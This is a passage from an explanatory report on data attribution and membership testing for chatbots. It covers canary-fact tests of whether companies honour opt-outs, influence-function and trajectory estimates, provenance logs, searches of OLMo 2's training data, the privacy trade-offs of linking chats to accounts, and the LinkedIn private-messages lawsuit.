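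A positive result is also weak evidence. Its chance is about 0.225% if the company trains on chats in this way, including positive results by luck, and 0.1% if it does not train on chats at all. A positive result would therefore little more than double the odds that the company trains on the user's chats. Adding copies of the mark would help far more than lengthening the list of alternatives.

### Testing whether a company honours opt-outs

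A large group of users can supply those copies and also test whether opting out makes a difference. Suppose a regulator or a user association recruits 2,000 people with ordinary accounts and divides them at random into 40 teams of 50. Each team gets its own invented fact, with the answer drawn from ten alternatives. The organiser picks 20 teams at random to opt out of training, while the other 20 stay opted in. Each person includes their team's fact in 40 chats, in their own words.

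The organiser publishes a commitment to the facts and the list of teams before the chats begin. Nobody presses thumbs up or down, because feedback can override an opt-out, and nobody shares a chat by link. When the next model comes out, someone who doesn't know which teams opted out asks it all 40 questions.

A model that trained on none of the chats should get about two of each group's 20 questions right by guessing. Suppose it gets 12 right for the teams that allowed training and two for the teams that opted out. The chance of guessing 12 or more correctly is about 1 in 17 million, so the model almost certainly trained on chats from the first group. If the company had trained on the opted-out chats in the same way, the model would be expected to get 60% of that group's questions right too, and the chance of it getting two or fewer right would be about 1 in 200,000.

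This is good evidence that the company largely honoured the opt-outs. The negative result is meaningful because the model's score for the teams that allowed training shows that the test can detect training when it happens. If the model scored two out of 20 for both groups, the test would not show whether the company honoured the opt-outs. This could easily happen if the company noticed thousands of similar chats about invented facts and filtered them out. The test could also miss a smaller failure, such as a fault that let through one opted-out chat in 50.

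If the model instead got 12 right for the opted-out teams, the company would need to explain why, but the organiser would first have to rule out leaks, such as a participant posting the facts online, and the remaining exceptions in the company's rules, such as chats flagged for safety review.

Planting marks is feasible if companies select a large enough share of chats for training. Each team sends 2,000 chats, so a company that selects one in 20 would train on about 100 copies of each fact, slightly more than the 90 needed for the hashes in BLOOM. A company that selects one in 1,000 would train on only two copies, and each participant would have to send 1,800 chats to reach 90. A regulator with the power to order tests could ask for the selection rate before starting one.

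The test also needs a company that offers an opt-out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found ways to opt out at OpenAI and Microsoft but no clear way at Google or Meta, although Google's "Keep activity" setting could work as an opt-out.

Testing whether a company honours opt-outs is easier than testing whether one person influenced a model, because the opt-out test can combine weak traces from thousands of chats. It cannot show whose chats the model learned from, or whether those chats changed the model's answers about anything except the planted facts.

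Nobody appears to have published such a test of a chatbot that the public uses. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test in which users plant private marks in their data, ask the company to delete the data, and then check whether the marks still affect the model. When 5% of users took part and marked half their data, 30 queries were enough to bring the rates of false positives and false negatives each below 1 in 1,000. The experiments used small models that sort images and news articles into categories, and these probably learn such marks much more easily than a chatbot would.

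The closest test on real chatbots examined web search rather than training. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that showed each visiting program different invented details, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The team could tell from the answers which programs had collected the pages for which chatbot, including some that the companies had not disclosed. Some chatbots still repeated details after the team took the sites offline, because they or a search engine had kept copies. An organiser of an opt-out test would have to keep the invented facts off the web from the start, since deleting them later might not be enough.

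## Estimating influence from inside the company

Even a perfect membership test can't show what a conversation changed. The company is better placed to find out because it has the weights, the data and the training code. It can measure the conversation's influence directly or estimate it.

### Retraining without the conversation

The direct test is to train the model again without the heron chat and compare the two models' answers. The company can read the probability of an answer from each model, so it doesn't need to sample thousands of replies as a user would. The main problem with this test is random variation between training runs, which can be larger than the effect of one chat.

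Averaging over more runs helps. With n runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between runs on the same data. For an effect of size δ to be twice its standard error, the company needs

n = 8σ²/δ²

runs with the chat and as many without it. In the experiment where a user planted a false fact through ratings, one rating among 2,000 moved the log-odds of the false answer by about 0.015. If identical runs differ by 0.15 on that scale, which is an invented figure, n is 800. At $500,000 for each post-training run, also invented, the test would cost $800 million. For one rating among a million, whose effect might be 500 times smaller, n is 200 million.

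The company could use one set of training runs to study all its users by leaving a random half of them out of each run. Every run would then provide evidence about every user. But each of those models would have trained on conversations from only half the users, so training on a single chat might affect it differently from the deployed model.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the definition of influence should include the variation between training runs. They treat each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and define a text's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. A text can therefore have influence without changing the average. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree far more. Similarly,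 suppose every model trained with the heron chat suggests the rule in 30% of its answers, while without the chat half the models suggest it in 60% and the other half never do. The average is 30% either way, but the chat greatly affects how any one model turns out.

The company may care less about the models it could have trained than about the one it released. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats influence on that particular model as a separate question. The company can measure it with one extra run that keeps the original starting parameters, data order and other random choices but leaves out the heron chat. Any difference between the two models then comes from the removal, apart from small rounding errors in the hardware. The difference may not mean much, though, because training can magnify tiny disturbances. If removing any of 100 randomly chosen chats changes the model's answer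 about as much as removing the heron chat does, the content of the heron chat probably had little to do with the change.

### The influence function

Most methods skip the retraining and estimate its result with calculus, using a formula that statisticians introduced in the 1970s. Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters at which it is lowest. The slope at that point is zero, which is written ∇L(θ̂) = 0.

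Now reduce the weight of one example, z, by a small amount ε. The parameters move by Δθ to a new minimum, where

∇L(θ̂ + Δθ) − ε∇ℓ_z(θ̂ + Δθ) = 0.

For a small move, the first term is approximately HΔθ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, called the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient of the example hardly changes over such a short distance, so

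Δθ ≈ εH⁻¹∇ℓ_z(θ̂).

Removing the example altogether corresponds to ε = 1/N. An output f, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, then changes by its own gradient times Δθ:

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ̂).

The influence of the example is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

The gradient of the chat gives the direction in which the parameters move when the chat is given less weight in training. The curvature determines how far they can move, because it reflects how strongly the rest of the training data constrains them. The gradient of the output determines how much that movement changes the answer in question. Thousands of texts about bicycle tyres constrain the relevant parameters, so one more chat on the subject has little influence. A chat about the heron rule could have more influence with a gradient of the same size, because few other texts constrain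 what the model has learned about that rule.

An average is a good test case because removing a number from it is easy. If 1,000 numbers have a mean of 5 and each number x has the loss ½(θ − x)², the total loss is lowest when θ is the mean. For the number 25, the gradient is 5 − 25 = −20. The curvature is 1, and since the output is θ itself, its gradient is also 1. The formula predicts that removing 25 changes the mean by −20/1,000 = −0.0200. The mean of the remaining 999 numbers is 4,975/999, a change of −0.02002. The formula is slightly off because it ignores the curvature that the removed number contributed.

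Language models don't meet the formula's assumptions, which are that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom of the bowl. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train a neural network that far, and that its loss has directions that are flat or curve downwards. Standard fixes make H invertible again, but the formula then no longer estimates exactly what retraining would show. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend the formula by proving that, under certain conditions, it approximates the result of tracking an example's effect through a long training run, even when the loss isn't bowl-shaped.

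The formula also uses only the finished model. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), it therefore can't distinguish the effect of a text used in pre-training from that of the same text used in later training.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang adapted the influence function to neural networks in 2017. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues made it work for language models, including one with 52 billion parameters, by replacing each layer's curvature with a combination of two much smaller matrices. The highest-scoring texts in their study often resembled the model's output more in surface features than in meaning.

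Another way to save memory is to multiply every gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it to a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. TRAK and TrackStar do this. The methods that need the least computation leave out the curvature and only compare gradients.

Trajectory methods follow the training run instead of relying on the finished model. Suppose the company used a chat in the update at step s of T steps. In the version that Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removing the chat from that update changes the output by roughly

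η ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{s+1}) ∇ℓ_z(θ_s),

where η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Each bracket stands for one later training step. If the step size times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each step shrinks the chat's effect in that direction by 1%, and after 300 steps about 5% is left. This is one reason why a chat used late in training can leave more of a trace.

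MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of an output with respect to the weight of every training example by working backwards through the whole run. This requires the model's parameters at every step, which the software recovers by rerunning the steps between saved checkpoints, as *GUILD* (2026) explains. A company that has deleted its checkpoints or lost the order of its data therefore can't use this method on the original run. Training also has to be "smooth", meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines aren't smooth. Developers can often build a smooth version, but using it would mean a different run from the one that produced the released model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied the underlying technique to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

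Each output requires its own backward pass, which takes about as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by combining several outputs in one pass and estimating the individual results from a few such combinations. They tested the method on a language model with 92 million parameters.

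MAGIC starts from one answer and finds the influence of every training example on it. For a question about one user, it makes more sense to start from the user's chats. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a formula for this that tracks how one example shifts the parameters, step by step, to the end of training. The company could follow a user's chats through the run once and then estimate their effect on any number of answers. So far, they have demonstrated the formula only on small networks.

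In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation. They train the model a little towards a generated answer and, separately, a little away from it, then look for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two versions. When they removed the top 20 to 100 texts and retrained a small model, its loss on the generated answers rose more than when they removed the texts that three other methods ranked highest. The score measures the size of the effect but not its direction, so a high-ranking text may have made the answer less likely.

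### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers usually grade these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in an output. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

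MAGIC scored 0.97 on a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on instruction data, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, it scored 0.96 and the earlier methods about 0.25. These scores are for subsets containing 1% of the data, with all the random choices in training held fixed. They depend mostly on the examples with the largest influence, so a method could score well and still have a large relative error for a chat with little influence.

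Deng and colleagues tested single examples, which is closer to what a user would ask about. They retrained models after removing one example from one update and compared the results with estimates from two trajectory formulas. The older formula assumes plain gradient descent, while the new one accounts for AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter and that developers use for nearly all modern language models.

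| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation, older formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Same | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Same | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.67 means the method correctly identifies the more influential of two examples about 74% of the time. At 0.28, it does so about 59% of the time, which isn't much better than chance.

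Larger learning rates make the estimates worse because each step moves the model further from the point where the approximation is accurate. Errors also build up over later steps. For image classifiers, the new formula ranked examples almost perfectly when the team removed them from one of the last updates. So a company could probably say more about a chat from the end of post-training than about one from early pre-training. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of each example's error without retraining. For image classifiers, its correlation with the actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

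### What ends up at the top of a ranking

A method can predict the effects of retraining fairly well on average and still not find the texts that a person would expect. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For patterns and facts that only the model trained on all the data had learned, they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set.

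The best method scored 86% on phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% on reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, no method scored above 35%. A standard keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other tests. The team used a single random seed, so some of these figures might change with another run.

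Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. The model may have learned some facts partly from sentences that didn't connect the names. It knew about 660 of the facts that its training data supported, and lost only 261 of them when the team removed the sentences connecting the two names. However, the filter may have missed some sentences, and some answers may have been easy to guess. Still, if the company looked up which chats were behind an answer about the heron rule, it should expect many about herons or tie-breaks in general, and it couldn't dismiss them all as mistakes.

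The search is harder when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, fewer than 10% of them were in TRAK's top 50. The method Grosse and colleagues used fell from 70% to 45%.

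The training loss is part of the cause. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the tokens a model has learned best can contribute almost nothing to a document's score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor also helped on a separate set of facts. When the team deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest without the factor and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% when they used the original TRAK rankings.

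None of these corrections solves the problem of the two hundred users who each proposed much the same tie-break. Suppose the model's probability of suggesting the rule is 1 − e^(−n/20), where n is the number of chats that teach it. With 200 chats, the probability is over 99.99%, and removing one would lower it by about 0.00023 percentage points, as estimated from the derivative. The 200 estimates add up to less than 0.05 points, but removing all 200 chats would lower the probability to zero. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that summed document scores don't equal a group's effect. To measure that effect, the company has to remove the whole group.

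Two studies that did remove whole groups of training examples got different results. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern itself, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed randomly chosen similar sentences, and the drop was larger for every pattern in all five models.

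Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, also changed 2.5% of the data, but in post-training. They ranked example answers by their influence on whether a model declines unanswerable questions. In four open-weight models, removing the top or bottom examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. A test of refusals gave a similar result. One model's score for handling harmful requests fell from 79.2% to 78.4% both when they removed the examples that supposedly raised it most and when they removed those that supposedly lowered it most.

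The difference most likely arises because Dai and colleagues' models learned all their grammar from the sentences in question, while Luo and colleagues' models already had some ability to refuse or admit ignorance before post-training. A user's chats are usually closer to the second case, because the model already knows most of their content before it trains on them.

Luo and colleagues got much stronger effects by keeping the selected questions and rewriting the answers. On another refusal test, rewriting the most "helpful" examples to teach the opposite behaviour lowered the score from 84.1% to 41.6%, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 63.1%. So if a reviewer replaced the chatbot's reply in the heron chat before training, much of the chat's influence may come from the reviewer's words, even though a ranking would list it as the user's conversation.

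### Choosing the method that suits the claim

Attribution methods can disagree, so someone who dislikes one method's result can try another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, which compare gradients, the model's internal activity, the meaning of texts or the words they share. Agreement between families was low, and the rankings from gradients and from meaning had almost no correlation. Even within the gradient family, rankings with and without the curvature correction had a negligible correlation.

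Methods predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher more accurately when the two methods belonged to the same family. But the test let a classifier reverse one method's order separately for each output, so it could count two methods as agreeing when they ranked the documents in opposite orders.

The disagreement is partly legitimate because the methods measure different things. A text can closely resemble an answer without having changed the answer's probability. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could keep trying methods until one supports their claim. Suppose a user's lawyer tries one method from each of the four families and reports any that places the chat in the top 5%. If the rankings are unrelated, a chat with no special influence has a 19% chance of reaching the top 5% on at least one. With 12 unrelated methods, the chance is 46%.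 Testing several of the chatbot's answers raises it further. The company, in turn, could report only the method that ranks the chat lowest.

Both sides can prevent this by agreeing on the method, the output and the comparison group before anyone sees a score. They should also check the chosen method against retraining on a sample of other conversations, preferably from the same stage of training. Several methods can agree and still be wrong, because two methods that respond to shared vocabulary can make the same mistake.

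### Ratings and reward models

If a user's rating helps train a reward model, its influence passes through two rounds of training. The influence function suits the first round quite well. The reward model has an ordinary loss, −log of the probability it gives to the rater's choice, and the output of interest could be the score it gives to a flattering reply.

In the second round, a small change in the scores alters which answers the chatbot's model writes next, and therefore what it trains on later. A trajectory method that replays the original answers would miss this. A rough estimate is still possible, because a common form of reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities, p₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

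p(y) ∝ p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

If a rating raises the scores of flattering answers by Δr, their log-odds rise by Δr/β. With made-up values of 0.0001 for Δr and 0.05 for β, the log-odds rise by 0.002, and a 30% chance of flattery becomes about 30.04%. With a weaker penalty (a smaller β), the same rating would have more effect. Real training usually stops before it reaches the ideal result, so the actual change could be smaller or go in a different direction.

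The evaluations above don't cover this route. Deng and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to reinforcement learning, and *GUILD* applies MAGIC to systems that learn by imitating recorded examples, without rewards. For now, retraining the reward model is more reliable, and it takes less compute than retraining the chatbot. The company could train the reward model several times with and without a user's ratings and compare the scores for a fixed set of answers. If the gap is smaller than the usual variation between runs, the company is unlikely to find an effect in the chatbot.

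All these methods miss some uses of a conversation. If the company used the heron chat only to test candidate models, the chat contributed no gradient to training, so its estimated influence is zero even if the test results determined which candidate the company released. If the company generated 300 synthetic conversations from the chat and trained on them, the chat influenced the model through their gradients, and engineers can estimate that influence only if they know which conversations came from the chat.

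### What a company could tell one user

Suppose the inventor of the heron rule asks the company how their chats affected the model. The engineers first need to choose an output to measure the influence on, such as the probability that the model suggests the rule when somebody asks how a chess club should break ties. They also need to decide whether to remove one chat, all of the user's chats, or the chats of everyone who had the same idea.

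The easiest answer to produce is a ranking, for example that the chat ranked 40th out of two million conversations for its influence on this output. A high rank doesn't show that the chat had much effect, because some conversation has to come 40th even if none of them did. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken rankings could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

An estimate with a margin of error is more useful. The company might report that removing the user's chats would lower the probability of the heron rule from 30% to 28%, give or take three points. To justify that margin, it would have to retrain the model without the chats of, say, 50 other users and check how far its estimates were from the results. In this example, the true effect could well be zero, and the user would learn only that it was probably not large.

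The company can clearly attribute an effect to the chat when the effect is much larger than the variation between training runs. Suppose the rule appears in about 30% of answers from ten models trained with the chat and 1% of answers from ten trained without it. If models within each group differ by only three percentage points, the chat caused the increase. If the company had turned the chat into many training examples, it would have to remove those from the second group's training data too.

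It is harder for the company to show that a chat had no influence than to show that it had some. The company can show that removing the chat had no measurable effect on the answers to 500 chosen questions, and state how large an effect it could have missed, but the user can always propose another question. To rule out influence on every possible answer, the company needs records showing that neither the chat nor anything made from it was used to produce the model.

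## What company records could show

If a company still has the files it trained a model on, the simplest way to check whether they include the heron chat is to search them. A long exact match is stronger evidence than any test of the model's behaviour. But the files alone may not show whose chat it was, which models the company trained on it, or what else the company made from it. To find that out, the company needs a provenance log, which records where each piece of training data came from, how the company changed it and which training runs used it.

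### What a provenance log needs

A useful log gives each conversation an identifier and links it to an account, or to something the user can present later in place of one. It records the training setting at the time of the chat, which the user may have changed since, and any feedback that overrode that setting. It also records each filter's version and result. The log should include rejected conversations too, because otherwise the company can't tell whether a missing chat was removed by a filter or left out of the log by mistake.

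Later entries list every dataset version that contains the conversation and every training run that used those versions. They also link the conversation to its ratings, to reviewers' replies and to any synthetic conversations based on it. An invented log for the heron chat might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chat | Conversation 7F3A, account 5521, 4 March, training setting on |
| Feedback | Thumbs up on the third reply |
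| Selection | Random draw, one chat in 20 |
| De-identification | Filter version 2.1 masked one name |
| Human review | Reviewer replaced the second reply |
| Example answers | In dataset version 14, dropped from version 15 |
| Ratings | Thumbs up included in ratings set 9, which trained the reward model |
| Synthetic data | Source of 300 conversations, all in dataset version 15 |
| Training runs | Model A: version 14. Model B: version 15. Both: reward model from ratings set 9 |

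Suppose the user asks whether the company trained model B on the chat. The links show that model B trained on 300 synthetic conversations based on the chat, and that the reward model grading model B's answers had learned from the user's thumbs up. An engineer who only searched version 15 for the user's words would find nothing and might answer no. Model A did train on the chat, although the second reply it trained on was the reviewer's.

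Engineers can use these entries to identify what to leave out of a retraining test, although none of the entries measures influence. For model B, they would leave out the 300 conversations and the rating.

### WildChat and OLMo 2

Outsiders can do this kind of lookup for a few open models. Shi and colleagues tested membership on OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because among the open models they considered, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 were released with the data from every training stage. That data includes some WildChat conversations.

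Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models, in exchange for permission to publish what users wrote and the chatbots' replies. Users first accepted an agreement on collection, use and sharing, then confirmed in a second window that the team could publish their data. They didn't need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet (IP) addresses. It used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each IP address with a hash, a string computed from the address that doesn't reveal it directly.

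OLMo 2's post-training data came largely from an earlier Ai2 project. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents that project in enough detail to trace a conversation through part of the process. The researchers started with 241,307 WildChat conversations with GPT-4 and used 100,000 of them as example answers, so a GPT-4 conversation in WildChat had about a 41% chance of being selected. Filters removed conversations with certain keywords, such as "OpenAI", and the 5.4% that overlapped with the project's safety tests.

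The team also used 100,000 WildChat prompts for preference tuning, but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new answers from other models, which it compared with each other. Someone looking for their own conversation is therefore better off searching for what they typed.

The dataset version also matters. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models used a set of 939,104 example prompts, while the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models used a modified set of 866,138, so finding a chat in one set doesn't establish that all four models trained on it.

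Lambert and colleagues also had to trace data that other people had reused. They excluded the ShareGPT conversations because the users who shared them had never agreed to their use in training. Two other public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, also contained ShareGPT prompts, so a developer who checked only dataset names would have trained on those prompts without knowing it. The team removed the affected part of UltraFeedback and left out HelpSteer2 entirely.

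### Searching trillions of tokens

OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter chat model has 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, far too much to read through for every query. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there.

The phrase "the rule of the heron" has five words, and a text starts at each word and runs to the end of the phrase. In alphabetical order, these texts are "heron" (position 5), "of the heron" (3), "rule of the heron" (2), "the heron" (4) and "the rule of the heron" (1), so the suffix array is 5, 3, 2, 4, 1. The two positions where "the" occurs, 4 and 1, are next to each other. In any text, all occurrences of a phrase form one block in the suffix array, and the length of the block is the number of occurrences.

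To find the block, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes in total. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Anyone can search OLMo 2's data this way. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* describes a free service that counts how often a phrase appears in the full training data of the 13- and 32-billion-parameter chat models and retrieves the documents that contain it. If the inventor of the heron rule had used one of the WildChat chatbots, they could search for a dozen distinctive words from their messages and get an answer in under a second.

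A count of zero is less conclusive, because the search finds only exact wording. A phrase that includes a name won't match if the WildChat team's software masked the name. Searching for two phrases together can miss a document because, by default, the phrases must be within 100 tokens of each other, and the software checks only a sample of documents for very common phrases. According to the service's documentation, a search for "birds" and "oil" together might return zero for this reason. Searching for several phrases separately is therefore safer.

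A match also needs to be long to show that a message was in the training data. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram to choose comparison texts that were not in OLMo 2's training data, and even these shared 5.3% of their 13-token sequences with it on average. At that rate, a 200-token message that was not used in training would have about ten such matches. A match for a whole message of distinctive text does show that the message was in the data.

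Even a full match doesn't identify the person who typed the message. *WildVis* (2024) describes a public tool that searches WildChat by keyword or hashed IP address, but an address isn't reliable evidence of who was typing. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed mid-conversation, and many people can share one address. To limit this problem in a later, larger version of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 3,099 hashed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations. A claimant would need their own dated copy of the chat, ideally with proof that they had it before the dataset came out.

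### Tracing an answer back to the data

A user who starts from a suspicious answer can use a related tool. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that takes a reply from an OLMo model and shows training documents that share its wording. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every passage in the reply that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
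2. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the user's question and the whole reply.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average and covers the post-training data, so a WildChat conversation can appear in the results. In one example, OLMo 2 solved a competition maths problem, and a line of its calculation appeared word for word in a post-training dataset. In another, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the phrase in Hobbit fan fiction.

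The Tolkien match shows why shared wording doesn't establish influence. The model could have learned such a common phrase from many other texts. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply.

Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces also found in many other documents, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. The same problem would arise if a model explained the heron rule in new words.

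Lambert and colleagues measured the influence of WildChat as a whole by retraining their 8-billion-parameter model without it. On a test that compares a model's chat answers with another model's, the score fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. The average over 12 tests fell from 60.1 to 58.9. Changing only the random seed had moved that average by no more than 0.3 points, so the fall was probably due to the missing chats. Divided equally among 100,000 conversations, the 1.2-point fall in the average is 0.000012 points each, or 1/25,000 of the variation between seeds. A WildChat user can prove with a search that their conversation was among those 100,000, but searching can't detect the effect of that one conversation on the model.

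### What the companies say they keep

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can't search the training data themselves. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content by its staff and contractors. That log might show that a reviewer opened the heron chat on a certain day, but automated training can use a chat without anyone opening it. OpenAI's help page on data handling offers a form for privacy requests, but doesn't mention a log that links conversations to training runs or a way to have the training data searched.

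The companies can search their data by content, as Anthropic did for "Jones Foods" and OpenAI did for the goblins. Both were searches for a theme in a large amount of text. Finding one user's chat should be easier if the user supplies the wording, and harder if the company has only the account name.

### Privacy against verification

An account name may be useless for a search because the companies deliberately cut the link between accounts and training data. They have a strong reason to do this, because a log that connects millions of named people to their chats about debts, illnesses and affairs would be dangerous if it leaked, and could tempt an employee to look somebody up.

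Removing names from the text alone doesn't provide enough protection. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that later studies found sensitive data in WildChat that the automatic anonymisation had missed. *PromptPrint* (2026) treats prompt-writing style as a "soft biometric", a trait that can help identify a person but is less distinctive than a fingerprint, and tests this idea on 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. If writing style can help identify a person, an account number stored with the text makes identification much easier.

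Without some link between chats and accounts, a company may be unable to answer a user who asks about their own data, and it can't remove that user's chats from the next training set. It may also miss its own mistakes. If a fault lets opted-out chats into training and the company has already removed the account numbers, nobody can find those chats by checking them against the list of users who opted out. A company that would rather not have this information could also claim that it removed the link to protect users' privacy.

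There are ways to keep part of the link. One is to replace the account number with a keyed hash:

tag = HMAC(k, account number),

where k is a secret key and HMAC is a standard function that mixes the key with the input. The key matters because an ordinary hash is easy to reverse when there are few possible inputs. The older type of IP address, for example, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. With a keyed hash, somebody who steals the training data but not the key can't do this.

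The company could give the key to a small privacy team, which would compute a user's tag on request and search for it. But all of a user's chats would share a tag, so someone who stole the data could read them together and perhaps work out who wrote them. Adding the conversation number to the input gives each chat a different tag, but then the privacy team needs the conversation numbers, which may be unavailable if the user has deleted the chats. In either version, the company can still use the key to identify every user.

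Receipts would give users, rather than the company, the power to trace their chats in the training data. The company would generate a random number for each chat, give it to the user, store only its hash with the training copy, and delete the number itself. If the user later presented the number, the company could find the matching chat and give an answer, but it couldn't start from an account and find its chats. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* describes a simple version of this. The browser plugin gives each user a random ID without registration, and the user supplies it when asking for published conversations to be removed. A user who loses the ID can no longer prove ownership. With receipts, users would also have to trust the company to delete its copy of the number, and most people would probably never save a receipt.

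The third option is to search by content, as outsiders already can with OLMo 2. The user sends the company a copy of the chat, and the company looks for it in the training data, allowing for masked names and small changes. This needs no stored link and works for old chats. But the user must have kept a copy, and the search can't distinguish between two people who pasted the same text. It could also expose others. An employer who suspected a certain worker of writing an anonymous complaint could submit a guess at its wording and learn whether somebody had typed it. Requiring a long passage and limiting the number of searches would reduce this risk.

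For existing chats, a content search seems the best of the three because it creates no new record of who wrote what. For future chats, a company could easily add receipts, and the users most likely to dispute something later are also the most likely to keep their receipts.

### The LinkedIn suit

In January 2025, LinkedIn's evidence ended a lawsuit over training AI on private messages. Edelson PC's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed in California on 21 January for LinkedIn user Alessandro De La Torre, accused LinkedIn of giving paying customers' private messages to third parties to train AI models. De La Torre sought $1,000 in statutory damages under a federal privacy law, among other relief, and the proposed class included other paying customers.

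The complaint's claim about the training was an inference from LinkedIn's own documents. In August 2024, LinkedIn added a setting, on by default, that let it and its affiliates train models on users' "personal data and content". It revised its privacy policy on 18 September, the day the press reported on the setting. According to a linked FAQ, "another provider" might train some of the models, and opting out did not affect past training. None of these documents mentioned private messages. CPO Magazine's *Lawsuit Accusing LinkedIn of Training AI Models With InMail Private Messages Dismissed* pointed out that the suit offered no direct evidence that LinkedIn had trained on them, and treated the company's failure to deny it as evidence.

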